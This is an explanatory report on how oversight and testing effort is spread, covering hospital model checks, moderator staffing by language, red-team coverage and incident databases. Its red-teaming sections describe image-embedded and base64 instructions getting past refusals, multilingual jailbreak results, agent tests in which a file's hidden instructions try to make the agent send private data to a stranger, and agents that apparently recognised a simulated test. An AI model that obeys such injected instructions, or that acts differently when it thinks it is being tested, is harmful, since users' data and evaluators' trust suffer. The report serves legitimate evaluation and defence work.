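This is good evidence of what people in the field find hard, but it doesn't measure how common each difficulty is. In the largest workshop, about 84 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, with some choosing more than one role. The people who run AI systems day to day may therefore have been underrepresented, given their responsibilities.

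### Hospitals as the last reviewers

Better data exist for healthcare. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. They found that 65% used predictive models, for example to estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate, and that 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Among the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own health system's data and 44% had tested them for bias.

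About a quarter of US hospitals were using predictive models without reporting a local test of accuracy (39% of the 65% that used them). Hospitals were more likely to test if they built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. An independent hospital that buys its models and has little money to spare is therefore among the least likely to test them, but its patients are no less exposed to bad predictions. The hospitals reported these answers themselves, and a single test in the year of purchase would protect patients much less than regular testing.

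Local tests matter because a model can do much worse in one hospital than its developer expects. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a model from Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, occurred in 2,552 of them. The model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%, and raised alerts on 6,971 stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures may not apply to the current version. The researchers could find the problem only because they had the patients' later diagnoses, which a monitor that reads only the model's outputs would not have.

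A small hospital might not find a fault in its sepsis model even if it looked for one. If the hospital had 40 sepsis cases a year and the model caught a third of them, the model's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 50%. Pooling results with similar hospitals would narrow that range and would probably help more than asking each hospital to run its own study, though a pooled average could hide a fault at a single site.

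When local checks fail, regulators depend on someone reporting the harm. Babic and colleagues' *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (2025) examines the US Food and Drug Administration's main database of such reports, focusing on roughly 950 devices with AI functions that the agency authorised between 2010 and 2023. Nearly all the reports concerned fewer than five of these devices.

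The other devices may be just as dangerous as those few. A device that patients use every day has many chances to fail, and its users can often tell when it does. If software that reads scans overlooks a tumour, the patient may not learn of it for a year, and the doctor may attribute the miss to a difficult image. Babic and colleagues argue that the reporting system is poorly suited to AI devices, which can become less accurate as patients or equipment change, even if nothing breaks. To compare the devices' risks, the regulator would need to know how often hospitals use each one and to check a sample of cases that nobody has complained about.

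### Government inventories

To draw such a sample, a regulator or auditor first needs a list of the systems in use. US federal agencies publish one every year. For 2024 they listed more than 2,100 uses of AI and classed about 350 of them as affecting people's rights or safety.

The Office of Management and Budget replaced those categories with a single "high-impact" class in April 2025. A use is high-impact if the AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their likely impact, monitor them afterwards, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Other listed uses do not have to meet these requirements. This attempt to divide attention by possible harm, regardless of how well known a system is, seems sensible. But it depends on each agency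 classifying its own systems correctly, and an agency saves itself work by deciding that a use is not high-impact.

The rules have large exemptions. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to list individual uses, and the rules do not apply to national security systems. Agencies can also waive safeguards for a particular use, and some limited pilots are exempt. Secrecy may be justified in some of these cases, but they include uses where a mistake could be very serious, and outsiders cannot tell how well anyone reviews them.

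Other uses may be missing because nobody thought to list them. Participants in the NIST workshops asked when an AI feature in an ordinary commercial product is too minor to monitor, and they worried about staff who use AI services through personal accounts. If a benefits officer pasted a claimant's file into a personal chatbot account, the agency would have no record of it. The developer would have the whole conversation but could not tell that a government decision depended on the answer.

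## How do social media platforms distribute their human moderators?

AI companies publish little about how they divide reviewers' time among languages or groups of users, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires social media platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report how many people moderate content in each official EU language and how accurate their automated systems are in each. Content moderation also resembles the oversight of AI systems, because software screens the content, acts on much of it alone and sends some cases to people.

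Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content in the EU between January and June 2025, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Software made 81% of those removals, or about two-thirds excluding spam. But it made only 15% of the removals for bullying and 11% of those for violence and incitement, where a decision often depends on context. These figures don't give Facebook's rate of human review, because moderators also read posts they decide to leave up, and the report has no total for those.

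### Moderators and the volume of posts

The number of moderators for a language means little without knowing how much people post in that language, which the platforms don't report. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau et al., 2025) estimates this for X (formerly Twitter) and YouTube, using 375 million tweets from a single day and a random sample of about 26,000 YouTube videos. The study identifies languages with software and adjusts the results using labels from native speakers. Its moderator counts come from the Digital Services Act (DSA) reports of YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn between summer 2023 and autumn 2024. If a report left out an EU language, the study assumes the platform had no moderators for it.

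YouTube, Meta and TikTok had moderators for nearly every official EU language, but X, LinkedIn and Snapchat had large gaps. The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* reports that about 16 million X users in the EU (14%) had no moderator for their national language. The figures were 8 million for LinkedIn (16%) and 7 million for Snapchat (7%). Much of what these people post may still be in a language that has moderators. On X, according to *Language Disparities*, the languages without moderators accounted for an average of 31% of tweets in the countries where they are official.

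X had 27 moderators for every million daily posts in English, but only about two per million in Portuguese, Spanish and Arabic (9%, 7% and 7% of the English level). The gap was much smaller on YouTube, where the same three languages averaged 55% of the English level and most other EU languages had more moderators than English relative to the volume of videos.

Some of X's staffing choices are hard to explain by need. It had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although 78 times as many posts were in Italian. According to the Daily Dot, X's first DSA report, from autumn 2023, listed 2,294 moderators for the EU, two of them for Italian. The researchers suggest that some platforms may want one moderator per language, and that advertising revenue, wages and pressure from regulators could also affect staffing.

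The tweets date from September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk took over the company, while the moderator counts are from 2023 and 2024. The mix of languages may have changed since the tweets were posted, but only an enormous change would explain a gap of more than tenfold. It is less clear how many moderators each language needs, since harmful posts may be more common in some than in others. Even for English, the researchers caution that 27 moderators per million posts "tells us little about whether this level of staffing is sufficient".

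### German and Danish

*Is There a Human in the Loop?* (2024), by the Danish government's Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy, compares the reports that eight platforms released in April 2024. X listed 61 German-speaking moderators and LinkedIn 23, but neither had any for Danish. The table gives the counts for three platforms with more moderators. The table's later figures come from *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, by INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate.

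| Platform | German, April 2024 | German, winter 2024–25 | Danish, April 2024 | Danish, winter 2024–25 | Users in Denmark per Danish-speaking moderator, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 837 | 532 | 27 | 15 | 52,000 |
| YouTube | 352 | 250 | 18 | 19 | 289,000 |
| Facebook and Instagram | 223 | 470 | 6 | 39 | 733,000 (Facebook alone) |

TikTok had 14 times as many Danish-speaking moderators per user as Facebook, so the size of a language alone can't explain thin staffing. The actual gap was larger, because Facebook's six Danish-speaking moderators also covered Instagram.

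The number of Facebook users per Meta reviewer varies widely between languages, and smaller languages don't always have worse coverage. For the first half of 2025, Meta reported 635 reviewers for German and 23 for Danish, or one for every 52,000 Facebook users in Germany and one for every 191,000 in Denmark. But Croatia had one Croatian-speaking reviewer for every 41,000 users, while Poland, with more than ten times as many Facebook users as Croatia, had one Polish-speaking reviewer for every 181,000.

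### What the counts leave out

Some of the changes between reports are too large to come from hiring or layoffs alone. Meta listed 45 Portuguese-speaking moderators in April 2024 and 2,088 by February 2025, presumably because it had started to include teams that also handle posts from outside Europe. YouTube's count of English-speaking moderators fell from 17,507 to 4,187, but its later report also lists 5,747 "agnostic" moderators, who review material such as adult content without needing to know the language. These numbers don't show how many moderators YouTube had let go.

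A moderator who speaks three languages may appear three times in a platform's figures. Platforms also differ on how much work someone must do to count as a moderator. The Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy notes that YouTube included moderators who had viewed at least ten videos in six months, while other platforms listed people who could speak a given language. Hours worked in each language would be a far better measure.

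People may still review posts in a language for which a platform lists no moderators. Meta listed no Irish-speaking reviewers in 2025, but it had about 4,600 people worldwide reviewing content that doesn't require a particular language, such as nudity. A moderator could also use translation software, which may be good enough for an obvious scam but is riskier when the meaning depends on tone or slang. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* describes a survey that showed people Mandarin posts in the original or in English translation. English-speaking reviewers judged the harmfulness of the translated posts differently from native speakers.

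To make the reports easier to compare, the EU required companies to publish them in a standard, machine-readable template, with the first due by the end of February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says this makes consistency checks possible at scale. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, ran such checks on eight platforms and still found problems in the staffing figures. X listed more English-proficient moderators than its total number of moderators. Meta listed all of its moderators as proficient in English, although only 4% worked exclusively in it. YouTube reported 6,024 language-agnostic moderators without explaining what they did.

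The platforms' other numbers often conflict too. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content that broke its rules, but the EU's public database, where platforms must log every such decision, contained only about 170,000. The companies now use the template's common file format, but they still count in different ways.

### Well-known accounts and widely seen posts

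Platforms also divide attention by who is posting and how many people are likely to see the post. Meta says its software ranks content for human review by severity, virality and the likelihood of a violation. These closely match severity, exposure and probability, the three parts of risk. A celebrity's posts tend to rise in such a queue, which is reasonable because a harmful post does more damage when millions of people see it.

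When Meta's ordinary systems judged that a post broke the rules, its cross-check programme sent posts by listed politicians, celebrities and business partners for further human review instead of removing them at once. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to examine its moderation decisions, reported in December 2022 that these posts stayed up while they waited for a decision, which took more than five days on average. The board concluded that the programme seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to advance human rights, the aim Meta had given.

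Some accounts may deserve a second review. A rushed moderator might mistake a journalist's report from a war zone for propaganda, and wrongly removing it could do real harm. Meta's lists protected the people on them from such mistakes, but when the first decision to remove a post was right, the delay harmed everyone else. The extra reviewer time went to famous users without making the oversight of their posts any stricter.

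In March 2023 Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the board's 32 recommendations in full or in part. It declined to label most of the protected accounts publicly, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether those accounts still get gentler treatment. *New report finds asymmetry in social media moderation favors dominant groups* (Hendrix, 2021) describes a Brennan Center report on social media more generally, which found that marginalised groups often faced mass takedowns while dominant groups got milder measures such as warning labels.

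### Do thinner teams make worse decisions?

The effect of having fewer moderators per post depends partly on how harmful the missed posts are. The most direct evidence on this comes from a Twitter audit, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages from that same day in September 2022, with three people judging each tweet. Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online.

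About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter's rules prohibited them, but they were only slightly more likely to have disappeared than tweets that were not hateful. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than neutral tweets. Hateful tweets that drew more engagement were no more likely to be removed. If anything, the most widely seen ones were the least likely to be removed, the opposite of what one would expect if moderators focused on prominent tweets.

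Removal was also unrelated to language, so languages with more moderators did not get visibly better enforcement. This is only weak evidence that staffing doesn't matter. Hateful tweets are rare, so the audit could detect only large differences between languages, and so few were removed in any language that none could do much worse than the others. The company also changed hands during the five months, although the researchers attribute most of their findings to the earlier management.

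The researchers simulated a review queue to estimate what more staff could achieve. Software ranked tweets by how hateful they looked and how much engagement they had drawn in their first ten minutes, and simulated moderators worked down the list. With as many moderators as X reported in November 2023, the simulated reviews would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. The reductions were meaningful in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated".

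The simulation suggests that platforms should not aim for the same number of moderators per post in every language. About 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most of the engagement with hateful tweets in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many. The two languages differ both in how much people post and in how well the software can detect hateful tweets. Languages with poor detection software need more moderators to achieve the same protection, but they often have the fewest. The absolute numbers are less certain, because the researchers deliberately assumed a more labour-intensive review process than platforms probably use.

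There is a reasonable case that thin staffing leaves more harmful posts online, but the evidence comes more from this simulation than from observed differences between languages. The Mandarin survey also suggests that a reviewer who doesn't know the language may misjudge a post even with plenty of time.

### Can software close the gap?

Platforms answer complaints about staffing in several ways. Meta says it can quickly move reviewers between countries in a crisis. LinkedIn points out that its interface supports only 15 EU languages. Several companies are relying more on AI. According to Social Media Today (2026), TikTok's software acted on 93.8% of violating content in the EU without human review in the second half of 2025, and the company says 97.6% of the automated decisions were correct.

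The 97.6% measures precision, the share of the software's decisions to act that were right. It doesn't measure recall, the share of all violating content that the software catches. Trujillo and colleagues show that, in the new reports, Facebook gave its automated moderation a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%, so the software misses almost half of the violating content. Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100%, presumably after rounding.

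Moderation software can have a very high accuracy and still miss almost half of the posts that break the rules. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break the rules. Software with Facebook's figures would catch 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly act on about 22 harmless posts. That is about 502 mistakes in a million decisions, or an accuracy of 99.95%. A company could raise that accuracy just by having more harmless posts on its platform.

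Even the recall figures may be misleading. TikTok reported a recall of 93.8%, which is also the share of violating content that its software acted on without a person. This suggests that TikTok counted only the violations it had found, in which case a video that both its software and its staff overlooked would not count as a miss. YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements and 0.15% for users' videos and comments, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things.

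The law requires these error rates for each language, but only Facebook and Instagram gave them for all 24. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest reported by neither language nor country. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content.

Meta's report for the first half of 2025 has a cruder measure, the percentage of automated removals on Facebook that the company later reversed.

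| Language | Reviewers, Facebook and Instagram | Automated removals later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Irish | 0 | 6.3% |
| Croatian | 56 | 6.8% |
| Polish | 135 | 9.7% |
| English | 310 | 10.7% |
| Danish | 23 | 16.2% |
| German | 635 | 18.5% |
| Spanish | 3,045 | 20.6% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |

These rates are weak evidence for the companies, even though the languages with few reviewers do not have consistently higher ones. The rate counts only mistakes that Meta notices and reverses, often after a user appeals. Irish could have a low rate because the software works well in Irish, or because fewer people appeal and nobody on the review team can read the posts. The rate also excludes harmful posts that the software never removed, and Meta itself calls it only an approximate indicator of accuracy. To compare languages properly, Meta would need native speakers to audit a random sample of posts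 in each language.

Tonneau and colleagues also tested publicly available classifiers and GPT-5.1 on their labelled tweets. None could catch most of the hateful tweets without flagging many harmless ones, and results were particularly poor for non-European languages. Newer models and the platforms' private systems may do better. But *Think Outside the Data* (2025) argues that more training data would not be enough, because developers have designed language models and the methods of preparing text for them largely around English. These models and methods work less well for languages with complex word forms and for posts that mix several languages.

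Software is more useful for choosing which posts moderators should read than for judging the posts itself. The classifiers that judged tweets poorly still ranked about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2%, so moderators could find many of them without reading everything. Language models are also improving some automated decisions. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits them with a fall in adult nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by the second quarter of 2026. But nudity looks much the same in every country, so this fall is little evidence of how well language models judge insults in Tamil.

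### What carries over to AI systems

AI companies face some of the same pressures. If they want people to review conversations in Danish or Arabic, they have to hire staff who can read them or rely on translation, and a small market may not seem worth the expense. The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have released about human review, such as Anthropic's 50 transcripts a week, do not distinguish between languages. The same gap could therefore exist there without outsiders knowing. (Language gaps in safety testing before a model's release are a separate matter.)

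Social media platforms also get more help from the public than chatbot companies do. Other users can report a hateful post, and researchers could collect a whole day of tweets without the company's help. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who may not realise that it is wrong or may have asked for something harmful on purpose. An outside audit of 540,000 chatbot conversations would require the company's cooperation and a way to protect users' privacy.

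For the same reason, virality is a poor guide to how many people a chatbot's bad answer reaches. A platform can count the views on a post seen by a million people. A chatbot may give the same bad medical advice in a thousand separate conversations, each with an audience of one, and a queue that ranks items by reach would rank them all low. Grouping similar conversations, as Anthropic's Clio does, could reveal the problem. The developer might then be able to correct the model for everyone, while moderators still have to deal with new posts as people write them.

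Language also matters less for some AI systems. A coding agent's commands look much the same whether its user speaks German or Danish. Its reviewers need to understand the software it is changing, and a company could be just as short of people who do.

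## What do red teams and safety evaluations leave untested?

Developers can find some faults before release, which leaves fewer for monitors and reviewers to catch later. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a model's behaviour in context. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks and scores for comparing models. In red-teaming, testers try to make the system fail, acting as attackers or as ordinary users who stumble on a fault. Red-teaming takes more human effort than running a benchmark but can uncover kinds of harm that no benchmark yet measures.

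### A grid of possible tests

Each test covers a particular combination of product, language, user group, type of harm and setting. Coverage is like a grid with a cell for each combination. The numbers below describe a single product and are invented, except for the EU's 24 official languages.

| Dimension | Values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 24 | Danish, Maltese |
| User group | 5 | Children, people in distress, clinicians |
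| Type of harm | 10 | Fraud, self-harm, loss of privacy |
| Setting | 5 | Home, school, clinic |

These make 24 × 5 × 10 × 5 = 6,000 cells. If each cell took one working day to test, testing them all would take one person about 27 years. A company with 100 such products would have 600,000 cells, and a new version of the model could make many of the results out of date.

Even large exercises test few combinations of model, language and type of harm. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report a joint test by AI institutes and government offices from eight countries and the EU in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. They tested two models in ten languages for five types of harm, which makes at most 100 combinations. The work involved 46 named contributors and more than 6,000 newly translated prompts.

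Testing every cell in the grid would be wasteful, because many cells carry little risk and a result in one cell often helps predict the results in neighbouring cells. A model that refuses a request in English for help with a poison will probably refuse the same request in Dutch. Untested cells matter most when the possible harm is large and the results from tested cells don't apply to them.

### How Microsoft chooses what to test

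Microsoft's AI red team ran over 80 operations on more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. The team starts with the harm a product could do and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). It anticipates harms by asking what the system can do and where people will use it.

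The first question, about what a model can do, helps testers rule out some attacks. Large models can often read instructions hidden in an encoding such as base64, which turns data into strings of letters and digits. A small model may not understand the encoding, so testing that attack on it would probably waste time. The second question, about how a model is used, distinguishes between products that share a model. The same model might help with creative writing or summarise patients' records, and mistakes in the summaries could do much more damage.

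This is a sensible way to judge probability and severity, although the number of people exposed plays little part in it. The account also omits how many products Microsoft released without a red-team operation, so outsiders can't work out the team's coverage.

The team often attacks the whole product instead of the model alone. In one video-processing application, it found an outdated software component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems, which no test of the AI model would have revealed. In another operation, a model that usually refused typed requests for illegal content often complied when the testers put the instructions in an image. Input type is therefore another dimension missing from the grid above.

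Most safety research assumes a malicious user, but Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse when a system produces the same harmful content for someone who did not seek it. Their team has tested chatbots by posing as users who were grieving or considering self-harm. Other companies may choose their targets differently. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) examined six exercises from public reports and notes that industry teams do not disclose all their methods.

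### Which cells receive attention

Nobody has a full count of the tests that companies run, so several studies have counted research papers and published safety reports instead. These counts give a partial view of where the gaps in testing are.

Published research on high-risk uses is scarce. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 generative AI papers from five large companies and six US universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. They classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, or with business liabilities such as coding errors.

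Those percentages are shares of all the generative AI papers, so they don't mean that 96% of corporate safety research ignores these areas. The study found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. Its medical keywords included words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could have missed a paper that mentioned only patients. Companies may also run tests they never publish. But the search found only about nine corporate papers on medicine in over five years, after adjusting for shared authorship, so the area would look neglected even if the true number were several times higher.

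Languages other than English also get little attention. Yong and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications on language model safety and found a large and growing gap between English and other languages. Even non-English languages with plentiful data receive minimal attention, according to the summary of the review in *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026). The review also found that safety papers poorly document which languages they cover, which makes it harder to tell what has gone untested.

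Reuel and colleagues scored how thoroughly AI models had been evaluated for seven social impacts, including bias, privacy and environmental effects. They reviewed 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources published later, mostly by outsiders. On a scale from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

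That comparison probably exaggerates how much better outsiders do. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each impact, so a study that evaluated none of them was unlikely to enter the sample, while a developer's report counted even if it evaluated none. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation is. More importantly here, they found that outsiders mostly evaluate popular models from the US and, after those, China. They acknowledge that their selection favoured visible models but think the pattern still holds.

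In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information about 30 widely used AI agents. They found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards (developers' reports on a system's abilities and risks).

Missing information doesn't prove that a company ran no tests. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies provided substantive comments. The index covers agents that drew heavy public interest or whose developer was either worth at least $1 billion or prominent in AI safety or transparency efforts. Developers of obscure agents might well disclose even less, though the index lacks the data to confirm this.

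### Do results carry over between languages?

The shortage of multilingual research matters partly because safety training in English may not work equally well in every language. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can work less well in languages with little training data and in prompts that mix languages. Microsoft's red team tested Phi-3.5 models that had received safety training only in English, and found that their refusals and their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. But these languages, like English, are well represented online.

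The institutes' joint exercise covered more languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. People fluent in each language judged whether the models' answers were safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and the results for every language were within about 10–15% of the English result.

The averages hide larger differences between types of harm. Jailbreaks were the biggest weakness, and at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, models did worse in English than in other languages. A tester who assumed English was always the safest case would have missed this problem, even though English is the most heavily tested language.

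These results come from a single run of two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with few human judges per language. They are better evidence that gaps vary by type of harm than of how large the gaps are in current models.

Multilingual tests can also measure too narrow a kind of failure. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks measure safety by whether the model refuses. They miss conversations in which a user makes no harmful request but expresses a dangerous belief, and the model goes along with it. For instance, the model might congratulate a user who says they have stopped taking their heart medicine because they feel better.

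### From a model to a product

A developer usually tests a base model, but people use products built on it. The deployer may add a system prompt (a set of standing instructions), fine-tune the model by training it further on the deployer's own examples, or connect it to tools such as email. Each of these can change what the model does, and so can the users. Strauss and colleagues add that filters in a developer's own app may be absent when another company reaches the model through an API. PIRG, for instance, questioned the toy Kumma itself and found that it gave dangerous advice.

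An AI system with tools can act on a bad answer. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes another joint test by the institutes, of two agents in nine languages. Some tasks were requests to commit fraud. Others were innocent, but the agent had to read a file containing hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger.

The UK AI Security Institute reports a pass rate of about 40% in English. The best result in any language was about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other. The best rates for a few combinations of agent and risk reached 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier conversation tests, though the comparison is rough because the exercises used different models and tasks. An agent could also fail some harmless tasks by refusing them or being unable to use the tools, so a low pass rate does not mean that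 most runs did harm.

In a more recent exercise, the Korean and Singaporean institutes tested three agents on 12 routine office and personal tasks, with no attacker involved (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). In one task, an agent had to pass work files from departing employees to their replacements without passing on sensitive information. The testers scored correctness and safety separately, and they did not credit an agent with keeping secrets out of an email it never sent.

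TinyFish's *Agents That Complete the Task Can Still Leak* reports that, across 660 runs in January 2026, no agent was fully correct and fully safe in every task. The best model met about 85% of the correctness criteria and 84% of the safety criteria on average, but it met all of them in only 40% of its runs, and the weakest model did so in none.

The gap between 85% and 40% is unsurprising because a run has many chances to go wrong. If a task had ten criteria and an agent had an independent 85% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about 20% of the time. The share of runs without a leak is probably more useful to an employer, since protecting nine records doesn't make up for sending a tenth to the wrong person.

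Tests of base models are still worth running because nearly all the agents in the index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and a serious fault in one of them could affect many products at once. A bad result is therefore a warning to every deployer, but a good one is much weaker evidence that a particular product is safe. The deployer may be the only one able to test the finished product. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot, which can't anticipate every use of the agents that customers build on its platform.

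### Failures too rare for a test to show

Even a well-chosen test may be too small to catch rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million. A test of 5,000 prompts would have about a 0.5% chance of producing at least one such answer, while a billion prompts from users would produce about 1,000.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from a smaller test. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful one on the hundredth attempt. They define a query's elicitation probability, *p*, as the chance that it produces the behaviour. Measuring *p* helps testers even when every answer they first saw was safe.

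Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest *p*, and the method estimates how that top end grows as the number of queries rises. It first converts each probability to a score:

s = −log(−log p)

A higher *p* gives a higher score. Let s(n) be the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with unusually large or small values, suggests that the highest scores roughly follow a straight line:

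log(1/n) = a × s(n) + b

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to a larger *n*. Every tenfold increase in queries raises the score by the same amount, which is equivalent to dividing −log *p* by a constant factor, 1.5 in this invented example. The first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries.

| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least | Basis |
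|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 26% | Forecast |

A developer that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably see no failure. The forecast is that a million queries would probably include one that produces the harmful answer about a quarter of the time. An attacker who found that query could repeat it.

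Risk can also build up over many queries when none is especially likely to cause a failure. If each query independently has probability pᵢ of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

The researchers tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and some missed by far more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The lower rate matters because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

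The method has only been checked on deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, far short of billions of queries. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual query can shift the forecast considerably. Measuring *p* directly means sending the model the same query many times, so most of the experiments used the probability of one specific harmful answer as a shortcut. A smaller experiment that sampled full answers also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

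The most important assumption is that users' queries will resemble those in the test. Attackers change their methods when one fails, and new customers bring new uses. A forecast based on English questions from adults doesn't cover children who speak Danish. The method tests one cell of the grid more thoroughly without covering the cells next to it. Testers must also know which behaviour they are looking for before they can measure its probability.

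### Can automated testing widen coverage?

Software can write and run far more tests than people can. Microsoft's red team uses PyRIT, an open-source tool it built, to vary prompts, carry out known attacks and score the answers. The tool can also repeat a prompt many times to estimate how often that prompt causes a failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the growing number of products had made fully manual testing impractical.

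Forecasts can help red teams decide how to use limited computing power. Jones and colleagues compared a model that could write many attacks with one that needed more computing power per attack and could write fewer but better ones. Their method picked the more effective option 63% of the time, not much better than the 54% from always choosing the model that was more often the better option. When the choice made a large difference, the method was right 79% of the time.

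Judging the answers is harder to automate. In the institutes' multilingual exercise, an AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These rates are about as large as the differences between languages the exercise was meant to measure, so a test that relied only on the judge could have ranked the languages wrongly. The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the sample would need, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

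Automated translation and simulated users have problems too. The Canadian team found that machine translation into Cantonese often slipped into Mandarin and needed heavy editing. In the Korean and Singaporean test, another AI model played the user, and it sometimes swapped roles with the agent. Some agents' behaviour also suggested they had recognised the simulation, so it is less certain that they would act the same way in real use.

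Combining software and people looks more promising than using either alone. Suppose software ran 100 prompts in each of the 6,000 cells above, and an AI judge mislabelled 10% of the 600,000 answers, leaving 60,000 wrong labels. People could check ten answers in every cell, at two minutes each, in 2,000 hours. That is a little over one person's working year, compared with 27 years to test every cell by hand. They would check 2,500 answers in each language, enough to show where the judge was unreliable. The company would still need reviewers to cover all 24 languages, and specialists for subjects such as medicine, where Bullwinkel and colleagues found AI judges less reliable.

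Testing software also depends on people to decide what to test. Microsoft's red team began examining how scammers might use persuasive models because its members noticed that newer models might be better at persuasion. They then connected a language model to speech software and built a working demonstration of an automated phone-style scam. A tool that only varied prompts from existing benchmarks probably would not have produced that test.

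## What do AI incident reports show, and what do they miss?

Tests before release miss many faults, and some are discovered only after an AI system has harmed someone. Outsiders learn of such cases mainly from journalists, courts and public databases of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment involving an AI system. Researchers and insurers use these databases to judge which harms are common or growing. But the databases contain only cases that somebody noticed and wrote about, so using them to decide which systems to review might send reviewers back to those that already get the most attention.

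### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes an incident and group it with other reports of the same event. The database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) examined it for *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some use keyword alerts or search in other languages with translation software.

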